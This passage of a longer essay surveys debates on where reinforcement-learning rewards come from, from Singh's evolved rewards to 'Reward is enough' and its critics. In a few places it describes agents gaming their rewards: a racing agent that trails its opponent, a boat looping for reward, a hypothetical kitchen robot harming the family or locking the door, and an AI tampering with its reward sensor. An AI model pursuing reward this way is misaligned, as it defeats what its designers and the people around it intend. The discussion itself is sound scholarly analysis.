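Singh and colleagues did this with a learner that used Q-learning on a grid of 36 squares. Two corners held boxes. A closed box always contained food. When the learner opened it, the box was half-open for one step and then fully open, and the food escaped, so the learner had to eat on the step right after opening the box. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 at each step. Only meals added to fitness, and each added 1.

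In the more revealing version, there was no food at all for the first 10,000 of the learner's 20,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one was this:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 |

A hungry learner received a reward of −0.05 nearly all the time, so a half-open box was a small relief, worth 0.04. This led it to practise opening boxes during the first 10,000 steps, before any food appeared. When food did appear, the learner was eating at full speed almost at once. A learner rewarded only for meals began to learn that boxes were worth opening only at step 10,000.

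Singh and colleagues offer an independent explanation for the drive to explore, which Chomsky had questioned in the case of Tolman's rats. Their learner finds opening boxes rewarding because, over many lives in worlds where food comes in boxes, learners that did so ate more. The experiment explains why an animal might be born finding some useless activities pleasant. It doesn't explain the rats' map of the maze, since the learner acquired a habit and the designers had already divided its world into squares.

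A second experiment shows how finely evolution might have to tune such a liking. Food and water were in different corners, and a thirsty learner could not eat. Fitness depended only on not being hungry. When the learner was hungry, the best reward function gave it 0.04 less reward if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst. But if a reward function made not being thirsty too attractive, the learner kept drinking and ate too little.

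A learner with unlimited time would presumably have worked out for itself that it needed water in order to eat. Sorg, Singh and Lewis develop this point in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, arguing that well-chosen internal rewards can make up for an agent's limitations. On this view, the right reward depends on the learner as well as the task, and a designer who uses the goal itself as the reward may be making a mistake.

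Searching 54,000 reward functions takes more than a billion steps, even with only one life of 20,000 steps per function, and picking one supplies about 16 bits of information. The designers had also narrowed the search beforehand. In the box experiment, they let rewards depend only on hunger and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed, and "open" was one of the learner's actions. If they had let rewards depend on everything the learner sensed, a reward function that favoured half-open boxes would have been one of vastly more possibilities.

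### Whether fitness needs an author

Singh and colleagues defined the fitness function F themselves, as one point per meal. A critic who asks who defined the rewards can therefore also ask who defined fitness. This is a fair question about a simulation, where the programmer defines fitness.

In nature, tastes that help rats to breed become more common without anyone writing F, because some rats leave more young than others and the young take after their parents. A biologist can calculate a fitness score for each rat afterwards, but the calculation doesn't affect how the rats evolve. Selection produces these tastes without an intelligent designer, so the explanation isn't circular.

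It is possible to build a simulation like this too, with no fitness score anywhere in it. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, put creatures in a walled space where they spend energy by moving and gain it by eating. A creature with more energy is more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Its reward at each step is

r = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (force of its movements)

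A child inherits its parent's two weights, with random changes, but nothing the parent learned. All the weights started close to 0. After 300 to 400 generations, the weight for food was positive for almost every creature in all five runs, and mostly above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10.

Kanagawa and Doya had also predicted a negative weight for movement, like fatigue, because movement uses energy. The weight was slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two. They guess that a liking for movement gets newborn creatures going before they have found any food. The prediction's failure in two runs is useful because explanations by selection, like the law of effect, are suspected of being circular. If "fit" just means "survived", then "the fit survive" can't be false. Here, the energy in food was known before any creature had evolved, so the results could contradict the prediction.

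Kanagawa and Doya still designed the creatures' world. They decided that reward could depend only on food and movement, and they had to choose carefully how much energy the creatures used. When they doubled the energy needed for movement, the population died out in all ten runs. When they made food plentiful, the reward weight for food rarely grew large, apparently because creatures could live well enough without a strong reward for eating.

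For animals, then, selection does end the regress of definers, but what it provides is limited in other ways. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a creature's fitness depends on other creatures that are also learning and evolving, so evolution has no clear fixed reward function to converge on. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that learning from reward gives evolution a starting point, after which mutations let other kinds of information guide learning directly, and the species comes to rely less on explicit rewards. Selection is also too slow to have given anybody a reward for checkmate or for paying off a mortgage.

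### Reward as a need met

An inherited reward doesn't have to be a list of good things. In 2014 the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed that it is a calculation about the body. The body has set points, such as a certain level of water or a certain temperature. Let D be the distance between the present level and the set point. An event is then rewarding by the amount that it reduces this distance:

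r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose that a rat drinks 3 units of water. If it was 4 units short, D falls from 4 to 1 and the reward is 3. If it was 2 units short, it overshoots by 1, so D falls from 2 to 1 and the reward is 1. If it wasn't thirsty at all, D rises from 0 to 3 and the same drink costs it 3. (Keramati and Gutkin use a curved measure of distance and several needs at once. With a curve, a given drink is worth more to a very thirsty rat than to a slightly thirsty one, which plain distance misses.)

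Premack had shown that whether water reinforces running depends on how much the rat has drunk lately. This formula goes some way towards explaining why. It also links what the learner is paid to what its body requires. Write D₀ for the distance at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the distances after each step. The discounted total of the rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

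The rat can't change D₀, so if γ is below 1, it gets the most reward by keeping the later distances small, especially in the near future. Without discounting, the total reward would depend only on the first and last distances, so a week of thirst in between would not change it.

Under this formula, the state has to include the deficit, so the animal needs some way to sense it. If a rat's state is only "at the water tube", an identical drink sometimes gives a reward of 3 and sometimes a reward of -3. If the two happen equally often, the rat's entry for drinking stays near 0 and it learns nothing useful.

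Evolution determines which quantities have set points and what those set points are. Rewards that meet no known bodily need, such as the monkeys' view from a window, are harder to explain. Singh and colleagues mention electrical stimulation of the brain and addictive drugs as further cases that seem to call for a different account. One could add a set point for views from windows, but Chomsky's warning about drives would then apply, unless somebody found independent evidence for that set point.

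### Agents that set their own goals

People also pursue goals that come from neither their bodies nor their ancestors, such as collecting stamps. In 2022 Cédric Colas and colleagues surveyed programs that also set their own goals. They call these programs autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". Each goal combines a description, such as "the block is in the left corner", with a function that checks whether the description has come true and supplies the reward. The program produces goals, chooses one to practise, and learns a policy that takes the goal as part of its input.

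Practising goals at random wastes most attempts if most of the goals are trivial or impossible. A common solution is to choose the goals on which the program is improving fastest. Suppose that between its last two batches of attempts, its success rate stayed at 100% on one goal, stayed at 0% on a second, and rose from 30% to 55% on a third. The program practises the third. When its progress there levels off, it switches to another goal, perhaps the second if that has become possible by then.

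Many such programs also learn from failures. If a robot tries to push a block to the left corner and the block ends up by the wall instead, the robot can store the attempt as a success at a different goal, getting the block to the wall.

This helps with the problem of actions. Suppose the imaginary rat that could only issue muscle commands takes places as its goals. Every sequence of commands ends in some place, so the rat succeeds at reaching somewhere from the first second. By practising reaching each of the maze's two arms, it could learn "go left" and "go right" for itself, actions that the method of looking for doorways could not produce.

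But somebody has to decide that goals are places. The rat could equally well have tried to reach every possible arrangement of its toes. In most of the programs that Colas and colleagues reviewed, engineers had defined the range of goals in advance, often along with the function that checks whether they have been reached. The preference for fast improvement is also a fixed reward that the program didn't choose. Bailey (2024) describes simulated creatures that revise their rewards as their surroundings change, but they can't revise the rule that governs those revisions. Programs that set their own goals have far more goals than anyone wrote down, but they still depend on at least one standard that somebody wrote, as Batali and Grundy's regress would lead one to expect.

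### Two rewards in one bird

All these accounts assume that a learner has one reward at a time. Steven Byrnes, who writes about brains and AI safety, doubts that a brain could work like that. His *Reward Is Not Enough* is a reply to a 2021 paper which claimed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. In it, he imagines designing a young songbird. The bird has to learn to sing, and its brain already contains something that can judge how good a song sounds. It also has to divide its time between practising and looking for food.

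Suppose a bird's song has quality q, from 0 to 1, and looking for food always gives a reward of 0.5. If the reward for singing is q, a bird whose song has quality 0.2 goes off to look for food, so the birds that most need practice get the least. If the reward is 1 − q, the same bird gets 0.8 and keeps practising, but it gets more reward the worse it sings, so it learns to sing badly. Byrnes also considers rewarding improvement, but this gives too little reward to a bird that sings badly and is improving slowly, which should keep practising anyway.

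The solution is to send different signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the voice gets q, and the part that decides how to spend the morning gets 1 − q. Byrnes, citing work by the neuroscientists Fee and Goldberg, says evolution produced this solution.

Byrnes's claim is persuasive as a claim about what can feasibly work within one life. If the bird were rewarded only for attracting a mate, the reward would come months later, after thousands of notes, and would contain almost no information about which notes were wrong. A single reward could still be enough in principle, because the best policy for attracting a mate would include both practising and singing well. Byrnes grants that reward produced birdsong if the whole of evolution counts as a process that maximises reward, but he thinks this is trivial.

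In his other example, a man called Ned is camping in the outback when he hears a scuttling noise, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. Suppose his brain responds to the fright by changing every connection that contributed to it. Ned would sensibly become less keen on camping, but he would also become less likely to open his eyes when he hears a noise, and less likely to recognise a spider. Byrnes concludes that perception has to learn mainly by prediction, and that the main reward signal must not train it.

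This danger arises only when the reward comes from the learner's own perception. Ned can reduce his fright by not seeing the spider, but he can't avoid a bite that way. U-Tree uses reward to form its states, yet it also avoids the problem, because predicting frights requires recognising spiders. Byrnes's example therefore shows that a learner should not choose its states for the pleasure they give, but it doesn't rule out using reward to form them.

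### Tasks that no reward expresses

Researchers commonly assume that a suitable reward exists for any task. Richard Sutton and Michael Littman stated this as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Precup and colleagues tested the hypothesis for the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the present state and action and perhaps the next state. They imagined a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, by reward alone. Alice may state her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of courses of events. For each type, they found tasks that no reward of this kind can convey.

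One of their cases is small enough to prove here. Picture a watchman who walks back and forth all night between gate A and gate B. At each gate he can lock it or leave it open, and whatever he does, he then walks to the other. His employer wants exactly one gate locked and doesn't mind which. Let a_L and a_O be the rewards for locking gate A and for leaving it open, and b_L and b_O the same for gate B. He starts at A, so he collects a reward there at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and at B at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. Every total has the common factor 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which can be left out:

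| Policy | Acceptable | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lock A, leave B open | Yes | a_L + γb_O |
| Leave A open, lock B | Yes | a_O + γb_L |
| Lock both | No | a_L + γb_L |
| Leave both open | No | a_O + γb_O |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to a_L + a_O + γ(b_L + b_O), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy were worth more than each unacceptable one, the first sum would be larger than the second. The sums are equal, so no choice of the four numbers works. Paying for a locked A and an open B, for instance, makes the first acceptable policy worth the most, but makes the second worth less than either unacceptable one.

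If the state also includes what the watchman did at the last gate, and he gets a reward of 1 whenever he does the opposite, then always alternating gets him 1 at every step after the first, and any other behaviour gets him less. This removes the obstacle, even though the reward is still a single number that depends on the present state and action. The watchman's employer needs the right states to write a reward, just as the designer of the rat's maze needed to know the reward to choose good states, so whoever defines one partly defines the other.

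Abel and colleagues kept to the usual kind of reward partly because putting the whole history into the state every time would be impractical. They also show that, for any finite environment and any task of their three types, an efficient procedure can either construct a reward that conveys the task or establish that none exists. If none exists, Alice knows that her states may need more detail. But to use the procedure, she must already be able to say which policies she would accept, and in the pole-balancing program, with its 162 boxes, there are 2¹⁶² policies to consider.

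To see whether such failures are common, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, no reward could convey some of the sets, and the share that a reward could convey fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People's tasks aren't random sets, so this is only a rough guide to how often a designer would be unable to find a reward that conveys the task.

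In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney worked out exactly what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as preferences between courses of events, including gambles on them. Four of their five conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice. The preferences must cover every pair of options, and if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A must be preferred to C. Mixing the same third possibility into two gambles must not reverse a preference between them. No outcome may be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else, which rules out a goal such as "never accept any risk of death".

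The fifth condition concerns time. Its simplest form, without discounting, requires that for any step t and any two continuations X and Y, a coin toss between "t, then X" and "Y" is exactly as good as one between "t, then Y" and "X". Rewards that add up always satisfy this, because both tosses contain the same three items. If t is lunch, X is another lunch and Y is a walk, the first toss gives either two lunches or a walk, and the second gives either lunch and a walk or just lunch. Most people would prefer the second, since they don't want two lunches in a row. This preference breaks the condition, so no fixed reward for "lunch" can represent it. If the description of each step includes how full the person is, lunch when hungry and lunch when full become different events with different rewards, and the difficulty disappears, as it did for the watchman.

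### Rewards written by hand

Even when a suitable reward exists, someone has to find it. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) examines how engineers did this in some of the field's best-known successes. Even in Go, where only the result counts, the designers had to adopt a formal rule that computes a score for any final position, because human players end a game by agreeing that it is over.

The video game *Dota 2*, in which two teams of five fight each other, took more work. OpenAI's designers rewarded their program for a weighted mixture of game signals drawn up by people who knew the game well. When they based the reward only on wins and losses, the program learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while midway through training.

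Designers may discover that a reward is wrong only by watching what the program does, as happened with Sony's racing program for *Gran Turismo*. They had rewarded it for progress around the track and penalised it for leaving the track or hitting a wall. Behind a fast opponent, the program learned to follow, since it could still make plenty of progress without risking a crash. The reward was clear and the program did well by it, but this wasn't what the designers wanted, so they added a reward for overtaking.

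Mathewson, who works at Google DeepMind, concludes that rewards for artificial agents come from humans, and he expects this to continue. He argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if every new task needs a hand-written reward. He would prefer to learn rewards from people's judgments of what agents do, but warns that people are inconsistent and disagree with one another. He allows that an evolutionary search might find rewards without people, but thinks that it could take a long time and that people would still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour was any good.

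Kanagawa and Doya's creatures are a partial exception, because nobody wrote the weights that made food rewarding to them. But nobody needed the creatures to do anything in particular. Sony's designers wanted their car to overtake, and a search based only on information about tracks, tyres and collisions could not have discovered that goal.

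## The objection to reinforcement learning as a theory of intelligence, and the replies, 2015 to 2024

Reinforcement learning may still produce a useful program when an engineer has to write the rewards by hand, but as an explanation of intelligence it leaves out whatever the engineer had to work out beforehand. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive psychologist who also worked on AI safety, made this objection in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He probably wrote it in about 2016, since he counts nearly 80 years from Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938).

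Loosemore was arguing against a common warning about AI, in which a superintelligent program does something disastrous to get more reward, such as tampering with the sensor that reports it. He thought nobody could build such a program, because reward can't control a whole mind. He called that kind of control global reinforcement learning, but accepted that reward can control small circuits, where the signal is clear and the possible courses of action are few and short. He believed human brains contain some of these circuits.

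### Loosemore's extra machinery

Loosemore gives the example of a student in a library, working on a mathematics problem that needs L'Hôpital's rule, a method for finding certain limits. In his description of the behaviourist account, the student once tried the rule by chance and got a small burst of pleasure, which made her more likely to use it again. But she could also have jumped on the table and sung, or driven home for a sandwich, and there are quintillions of such options. Nobody tries them at random until one solves the problem, so something must already have recognised the kind of problem and narrowed the options to a few sensible ones.

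Another example is going to college. A student lives on very little money for years, then gets a good job and pays off the loan. The reward arrives up to a decade after the behaviour, and most people go to college only once, so they can't have learned to go by being rewarded for it before.

According to Loosemore, behaviourists dealt with such cases by adding to the basic rule. They might suppose, for example, that people keep records of what they did and occasionally look through them and strengthen some connections. He calls these additions "extra machinery". Each one made the theory more believable and left less for the reward rule to explain, until psychologists in the 1960s decided to study the machinery directly and stopped mentioning reward. Sometimes a person serves as the machinery. In a comment below the essay, Loosemore points out that an experimenter may use their own intelligence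 to package the stimuli beforehand, as the designer of the rat's maze did by including the light in the state.

So far this is hard to dispute, and the programs of the previous fifty years support it. But Loosemore also makes the much stronger claim that reward is pointless once the machinery is there. Programs such as AlphaZero and DQN do need a great deal besides reward, but reward isn't pointless in them, because changing it would change what they learn. Reversing AlphaZero's reward would turn it into an expert at losing, and Samuel had noted much the same about the fixed term in his checkers program. DQN's network starts with random weights, and without the game's score it would have no way to improve them.

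The student differs from the programs. If she stopped getting any pleasure from solving equations, she might give it up, but she would presumably still know when to use L'Hôpital's rule. Reward seems to affect whether she does mathematics more than how she does it. Loosemore's conclusion is therefore more plausible for much of adult human thinking than for the programs.

### Sotala's definition

Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, replied that machine learning researchers no longer mean by "reinforcement learning" what the behaviourists meant. He followed Sutton and Barto's textbook, which defines it as any method suited to the problem of learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward. Such a method may plan ahead, build a model of the world, or learn partly from examples with correct answers. The learner need not try things blindly, so the student in the library is not a counterexample.

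Loosemore answered that Sutton and Barto were bringing in extra machinery to make the theory work, just as he had described. He asked why, if the machinery consists of thousands of components working together, everything must end in a single decision that maximises a single number. He thought this last step would throw away the subtlety of all the earlier ones. He also claimed that in practice the other components had never become sophisticated, except in systems where they took over completely and the researchers gave up on reward.

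The complaint about the single number is weak. A chess player may think about king safety, pawn structure and the clock, but she still has to choose one move. If she prefers that move to the others, all things considered, she has ranked the moves, and a number is a convenient way to record the ranking. AlphaZero also uses its whole network to produce a single number for a position. A better question is whether one number can *teach* every component, and Byrnes's songbird example suggests that it can't do so within one lifetime. Loosemore's claim about practice has also held up poorly. AlphaZero, which appeared soon afterwards, had a sophisticated network and a search procedure, and its designers still used reward.

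Sotala's definition leaves Loosemore's question about the machinery unanswered. If every method of getting reward counts as reinforcement learning, we learn nothing about how a brain works by hearing that it is a reinforcement learner. Similarly, if "locksmith" meant anyone who can open a locked door, we wouldn't know whether to expect a locksmith to use a pick or an axe.

Another commenter proposed a more informative compromise, in which the human brain first learns from a vast stream of sensations, without any reward, and forms abstractions that describe and predict it. A crude, error-prone reward rule then uses these abstractions to choose actions. The commenter's evidence was introspection, which suggests that people are excellent at perceiving things and terrible at planning. Loosemore complained, fairly, that the commenter had not proved that reward was necessary at all, but this model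 at least specifies some of the mechanism and could turn out to be false.

### A forecast about computing power

Loosemore also predicted that reinforcement learning would never scale up, because the computing power it needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task. He set out the following scale, with some exaggeration for effect:

| Task for the learner | What it would need |
|---|---|
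| Balancing a stick on end | An Arduino, a small hobbyist's circuit board |
| Controlling a model helicopter | A PC |
| Playing Go or Atari games | Google's tens of thousands of processor cores |
| Getting by in the real world as an artificial rat | More than all the processing power on the planet |
| Cooking a meal | All the computing power in the local galactic cluster |
| Being as smart as Winnie the Pooh | Every molecule in the universe, made into a computer |

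A learner that keeps a table with an entry for every state does face exponential growth. DQN took in screens of 84 × 84 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁰⁵⁶, or about 10²¹²⁴, possible screens, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. DQN ran on an ordinary amount of hardware because its network treats similar screens alike. Loosemore's forecast therefore applies to the reward rule without such machinery, which nobody was proposing to build. Another commenter similarly argued that particular algorithms might have exponential requirements but reinforcement learning as such does not.

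He had also written that no reinforcement learner could control meaningful behaviour in the real world. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) mentions robots that learned from camera images, with a reward for each successful grip. They learned to separate an object from others, adjust their grip, and follow an object as it moved. These tasks are much simpler than cooking a meal, but the robots performed them in the real world and did not need all the planet's computers to learn them.

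The language models of the 2020s are better than Winnie the Pooh at most things. Companies train them partly by reward, but only after training them to predict huge amounts of text, which Loosemore could reasonably count as extra machinery. His forecast is wrong for reward combined with such machinery, but these models don't show how far reward alone would get.

### What "reward is enough" means

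*Reward is enough* proposed that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", where "subserving" means being a means to something. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Richard Sutton and Doina Precup, who wrote the paper, had done much of the field's best-known work. Silver led the work on AlphaZero, Singh had searched for the best rewards for simulated creatures, and Sutton and Precup had worked with Singh on options.

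Researchers had usually given each ability its own problem. They treated perception as labelling pictures correctly, language as parsing sentences, and social intelligence as finding the equilibrium of a game. Silver and colleagues argue instead that one goal, in a complicated enough world, demands all of these abilities. In their example, a kitchen robot gets reward only for cleanliness. To get a lot of it, the robot has to tell clean plates from dirty ones, handle them, remember where they go, predict a mess from what people are saying, and persuade young children to make less of one. This approach also explains why an ability exists. An animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs so that it doesn't get eaten, whereas a theory of picture-labelling doesn't explain why anyone would want the labels.

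Silver and colleagues claim that a great many ordinary rewards would produce much the same abilities. The theory would be trivial if a designer had to reward each ability separately, because one can always get grammatical sentences by rewarding them. In one of their examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, cut new pebbles from rock, or found a company. If this is right, it matters much less who defines the reward, because almost any definition would lead to similar abilities.

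The example depends on something besides the pebbles, however. Suppose that a robot can pick up 100 pebbles a day from the beach with no particular skill. It could instead spend 1,000 days learning to run a quarry, collecting nothing in that time, and then make 100,000 pebbles a day. With a discount factor γ per day, the two plans are worth

beach: 100 / (1 − γ)  quarry: γ¹⁰⁰⁰ × 100,000 / (1 − γ)

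If γ is 0.99, the beach is worth 10,000 and the quarry about 430, so the best possible agent stays on the beach and learns no engineering. If γ is 0.999, the beach is worth 100,000 and the quarry about 37 million. The reward for a pebble is the same in both cases, but only the more patient robot benefits from intelligence. Silver and colleagues count the way of adding up rewards as part of the problem, so someone still has to set γ. Even the more patient robot has to discover the quarry, and it would get no pebbles for 1,000 days as a sign of progress.

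Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, criticised the kitchen robot example in *Reward Is Not Enough*, a 2022 paper with the same title as Byrnes's essay. Silver and colleagues had written that maximising cleanliness must yield all the abilities on their list. Glukhov replied that the robot could instead get rid of everything that makes a mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, a person would have to add constraints and check them again whenever the family gets a new pet or has another baby.

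A robot that disposed of the family to keep the kitchen clean would be a serious problem, but it would need some intelligence to do so. The hypothesis has more trouble with a robot that finds an easier solution. It might lock the kitchen door on the first morning, and then it would have no reason to understand conversation or get on with children. Silver and colleagues note that a person might judge cleanliness by inspecting the kitchen now and then, in which case the robot would at least have to let that person in. Whether a reward requires an ability depends on whether there is an easier way to get the reward, and this has to be checked for each reward and each environment.

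### Histories in place of states

*Reward is enough* also changes the formal problem. The learner no longer receives a state. It receives its whole history up to time t,

H_t = O₁, A₁, …, O_{t−1}, A_{t−1}, O_t

where the O's are its observations and the A's its actions, and it chooses the next action by A_t = α(H_t). The function α is the agent itself, whatever it consists of. Reward is a special observation that arrives at every step as a single number.

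This relieves the designer of one of the three jobs, defining the states. Nobody has to decide that the rat at the junction should remember the light, because the history includes the light along with everything else. But a history never repeats, so α has to treat some histories as the same, and U-Tree and Hutter's formula show how much work it takes to choose which ones. Silver and colleagues leave that choice to the agent without describing how the agent makes it.

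As in Sutton and Barto's textbook, the agent's body is part of the environment, so the body determines what the agent can observe and do. For an animal, this reasonably answers the question of who defined the actions. A squirrel's nerves and muscles limit the commands its brain can send, and no intelligent designer had to think of them. But the actions are now muscle commands, so the squirrel has to find useful sequences of them. With artificial agents, somebody has also chosen the body. Glukhov points out that a self-driving car could not have invented lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, through trial and error and occasional human feedback.

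Silver and colleagues also conjecture that a powerful agent that learns by trial and error in a rich enough environment will in practice become generally intelligent. They offer no guarantee about how much experience it would need. They allow it to learn from much besides reward, for example by predicting its observations or watching other agents. They claim that reward is "enough" as a goal, not that it has to be the only thing an agent learns from. This leaves room for Loosemore's extra machinery, as long as it serves the goal.

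They also don't claim that the agent starts with no knowledge. A new-born gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. They say that experience by definition can't supply such knowledge, which comes from evolution in animals and from design in artificial agents.

### Whether reward can create anything

Herbert Roitblat thinks this leaves out most of what matters. In *Building artificial intelligence*, a TechTalks article replying to Silver and colleagues, he argues that rewards "select among available alternatives but they cannot create those alternatives". A mouse thrown into a dark cave will not learn to fly and find its way by echoes like a bat, however well we reward it. Evolution might produce these abilities over millions of years, because mutations keep supplying new variants, but selection would still be only half of the process. Roitblat says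 that in reinforcement learning the actions have to exist before reward can make them more likely, and that they come from genes in animals and from designers in programs.

Taken literally, the argument proves too much. Suppose a program can press any of 30 keys and is rewarded for typing a certain 400-character poem. The poem is one of the 30⁴⁰⁰ texts the keyboard allows, so in a sense it was available from the start. But the same is true of every poem composed on a typewriter, and we don't credit those poems to the typewriter's maker.

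The argument is much stronger as a point about search. A program that types at random and is rewarded only for the complete poem will need about 10⁵⁹¹ attempts on average, which is too many to be feasible. If it is rewarded after each correct character, it needs at most 30 tries per character, or 12,000 keystrokes in all. But whoever gives those rewards must already have the poem, so the search finds nothing new.

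AlphaZero avoided both cases. Random play sometimes beats random play, so the program had wins to learn from at the start, and because it played against itself, its opponent improved as it did. The rules of chess also define checkmate without specifying how to reach it. When a task has both features, reward can lead a learner to moves that no designer had thought of. Roitblat's argument is strongest when a task lacks one of them, as with obtaining a diamond in Minecraft, for which the designers had to reward eleven earlier milestones.

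He is unimpressed by AlphaZero because it was given the rules and the search procedure, and never had to learn that it was playing a game or that it may not stack the stones in piles or throw the board on the floor. He sees no evidence that the same design could learn Monopoly. A generally intelligent agent, he argues, would have to choose its own goals and invent its own representations, and so far people have always done this for artificial systems. He groups Silver and colleagues with Skinner, whose hidden assumptions Chomsky exposed, and with Rumelhart and McClelland, whose hidden assumptions Lachter and Bever later exposed.

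Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, replied in a short note that he had seen many such arguments over the years, and that neural networks had always ended up doing what the critics called conceptually impossible. This is a good reason to distrust any claim that a program will never do something. But it doesn't show how much of a network's success is due to learning from reward, because the network may have had a great deal of help or learned from something else.

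A reader who commented on Roitblat's article made a better reply. The reader argued that nobody on either side thinks brains start out blank. Brains inherit mechanisms that pick out what to attend to, and survival and reproduction, which are rewards of a kind, shaped those mechanisms over many generations. On this account, the alternatives come from natural selection, which needs no intelligence, rather than from a designer. The reader also thought that *Reward is enough* contained an error, since people, like Tolman's rats, learn a lot without any reward.

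### The charge of circularity

Roitblat also accuses Silver and colleagues of giving a circular explanation of intelligence. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and measure success at a goal by reward. He compares their claim that maximising reward produces intelligence to the explanation by a character in Molière that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

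Part of this charge is correct, and Sutton has more or less admitted it. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he tells the psychologist Stephen Hanson, who also has a background in animal learning, that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent, "almost by definition". If that were the whole hypothesis, no experiment could count against it.

But getting a lot of reward does not by definition require perception, language and social skill. The impatient pebble collector and the robot that locks the kitchen door both do well without them. Researchers can also test this part of the hypothesis, provided they specify the reward, the world and the abilities beforehand. AlphaZero passes a modest version of this test. It was rewarded only for the result of the game, and it learned to play in a way that chess players describe in terms of king safety and piece mobility.

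With people the check is much harder, because nobody has written down their rewards. Hanson says that the rewards for writing, singing or dancing seem "non-existent". He also describes rats that had learned to press a lever for food. When an experimenter put a bowl of free food at the back of the box, they kept pressing the lever and ate from the bowl only when the lever was locked. Sutton replies that a simple goal can produce complicated behaviour, and that AlphaZero developed its own subgoals with winning as its only goal. But he later says that "we don't know what our rewards are", and suggests that they probably include understanding the world for its own sake.

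Sutton may well be right. But a theorist who doesn't know what the rewards are, and can add one for understanding, can explain after the fact whatever the singer, the dancer and the rats do. Meehl's Martian avoided this problem by testing the reinforcer in other settings, but Sutton offers no comparable procedure for human rewards.

### Internal state and Skinner

Silver and colleagues distinguish their view from behaviourism in one sentence. They write that reinforcement learning differs "in allowing an agent to construct and use internal state".

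Glukhov denies that this is a difference. He argues that stimuli correspond to states, responses to actions, and reinforcement and punishment to reward. He also says that even the most radical behaviourists did not deny that something goes on inside an organism. He quotes Skinner as writing that an organism behaves as it does because of its current structure, most of which introspection can't reach. Skinner thought we should explain behaviour by a person's genes and history until we know more about that structure.

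Replacing states with histories brings the theory even closer to Skinner's view, so that the two are nearly the same. In the formula A_t = α(H_t), behaviour depends on the history of everything the agent has met and done, and on α, which for a newborn animal is whatever evolution has provided. Silver and colleagues allow α to include internal state, but they make no claims about that state in their hypothesis, which they describe as "agnostic to the nature of the agent".

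Sutton gave Hanson a different defence. He admitted that he had not studied the old controversy carefully, but he took it to be about whether psychologists may talk about what is inside the mind, and he said AI researchers talk about little else. He is right about the field, whose journals are full of networks, models and search procedures. But his defence doesn't answer Glukhov's criticism of the hypothesis, which was meant to hold whatever is inside the mind.

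Some of Sutton's colleagues in reinforcement learning have since come close to agreeing with Glukhov. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), two of whom work at Google DeepMind, observe that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. Q-learning doesn't qualify, because it is only one example of what an agent might do. They call this focus on the environment a "behaviourist view", which they want to balance rather than fully reject.

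Abel and colleagues also object to treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the learner can stop. They want more caution about using reward to express goals, partly because a person may have no common measure for comparing a walk on the beach with breakfast. They still consider reinforcement learning a good candidate for a complete science of intelligent agents, but think it needs a theory of the agent first, which is roughly what Loosemore had been asking for.

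### What engineers still have to supply

Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, concedes even more, for practical reasons. Matthew Taylor works at the University of Alberta, where Sutton also teaches. He leaves aside Atari and board games and considers tasks with real consequences, such as trading stocks or having a robot clean a room. He says an agent can't learn these tasks until a person has specified the actions, the states and the reward.

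Even choosing the actions takes judgment. An agent with too many actions learns slowly, and one with too few can never do the job well. If the actions are too low-level, the agent has to learn things that somebody could easily have told it, and if they are too high-level, it can't make fine adjustments. The reward has to make learning quick while matching the business's final goal. People may have to revise the reward after watching the result, as Sony's designers found. Taylor mentions a simulated boat that got stuck in a loop collecting reward and never finished its task.

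He knows about the methods that let programs find their own options and representations, but thinks they need significant further work before they can easily produce a better formulation than a careful expert would. He is describing the state of the art in 2023, and he allows that agents may one day learn tasks in the world by themselves. His argument is therefore a limited reply to "reward is enough", since Silver and colleagues could accept all of it and say that they were discussing what is possible in principle. But it undercuts one use of the hypothesis, which is to suggest that the formulation is a detail researchers can safely leave to others.

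### Mechanism or problem

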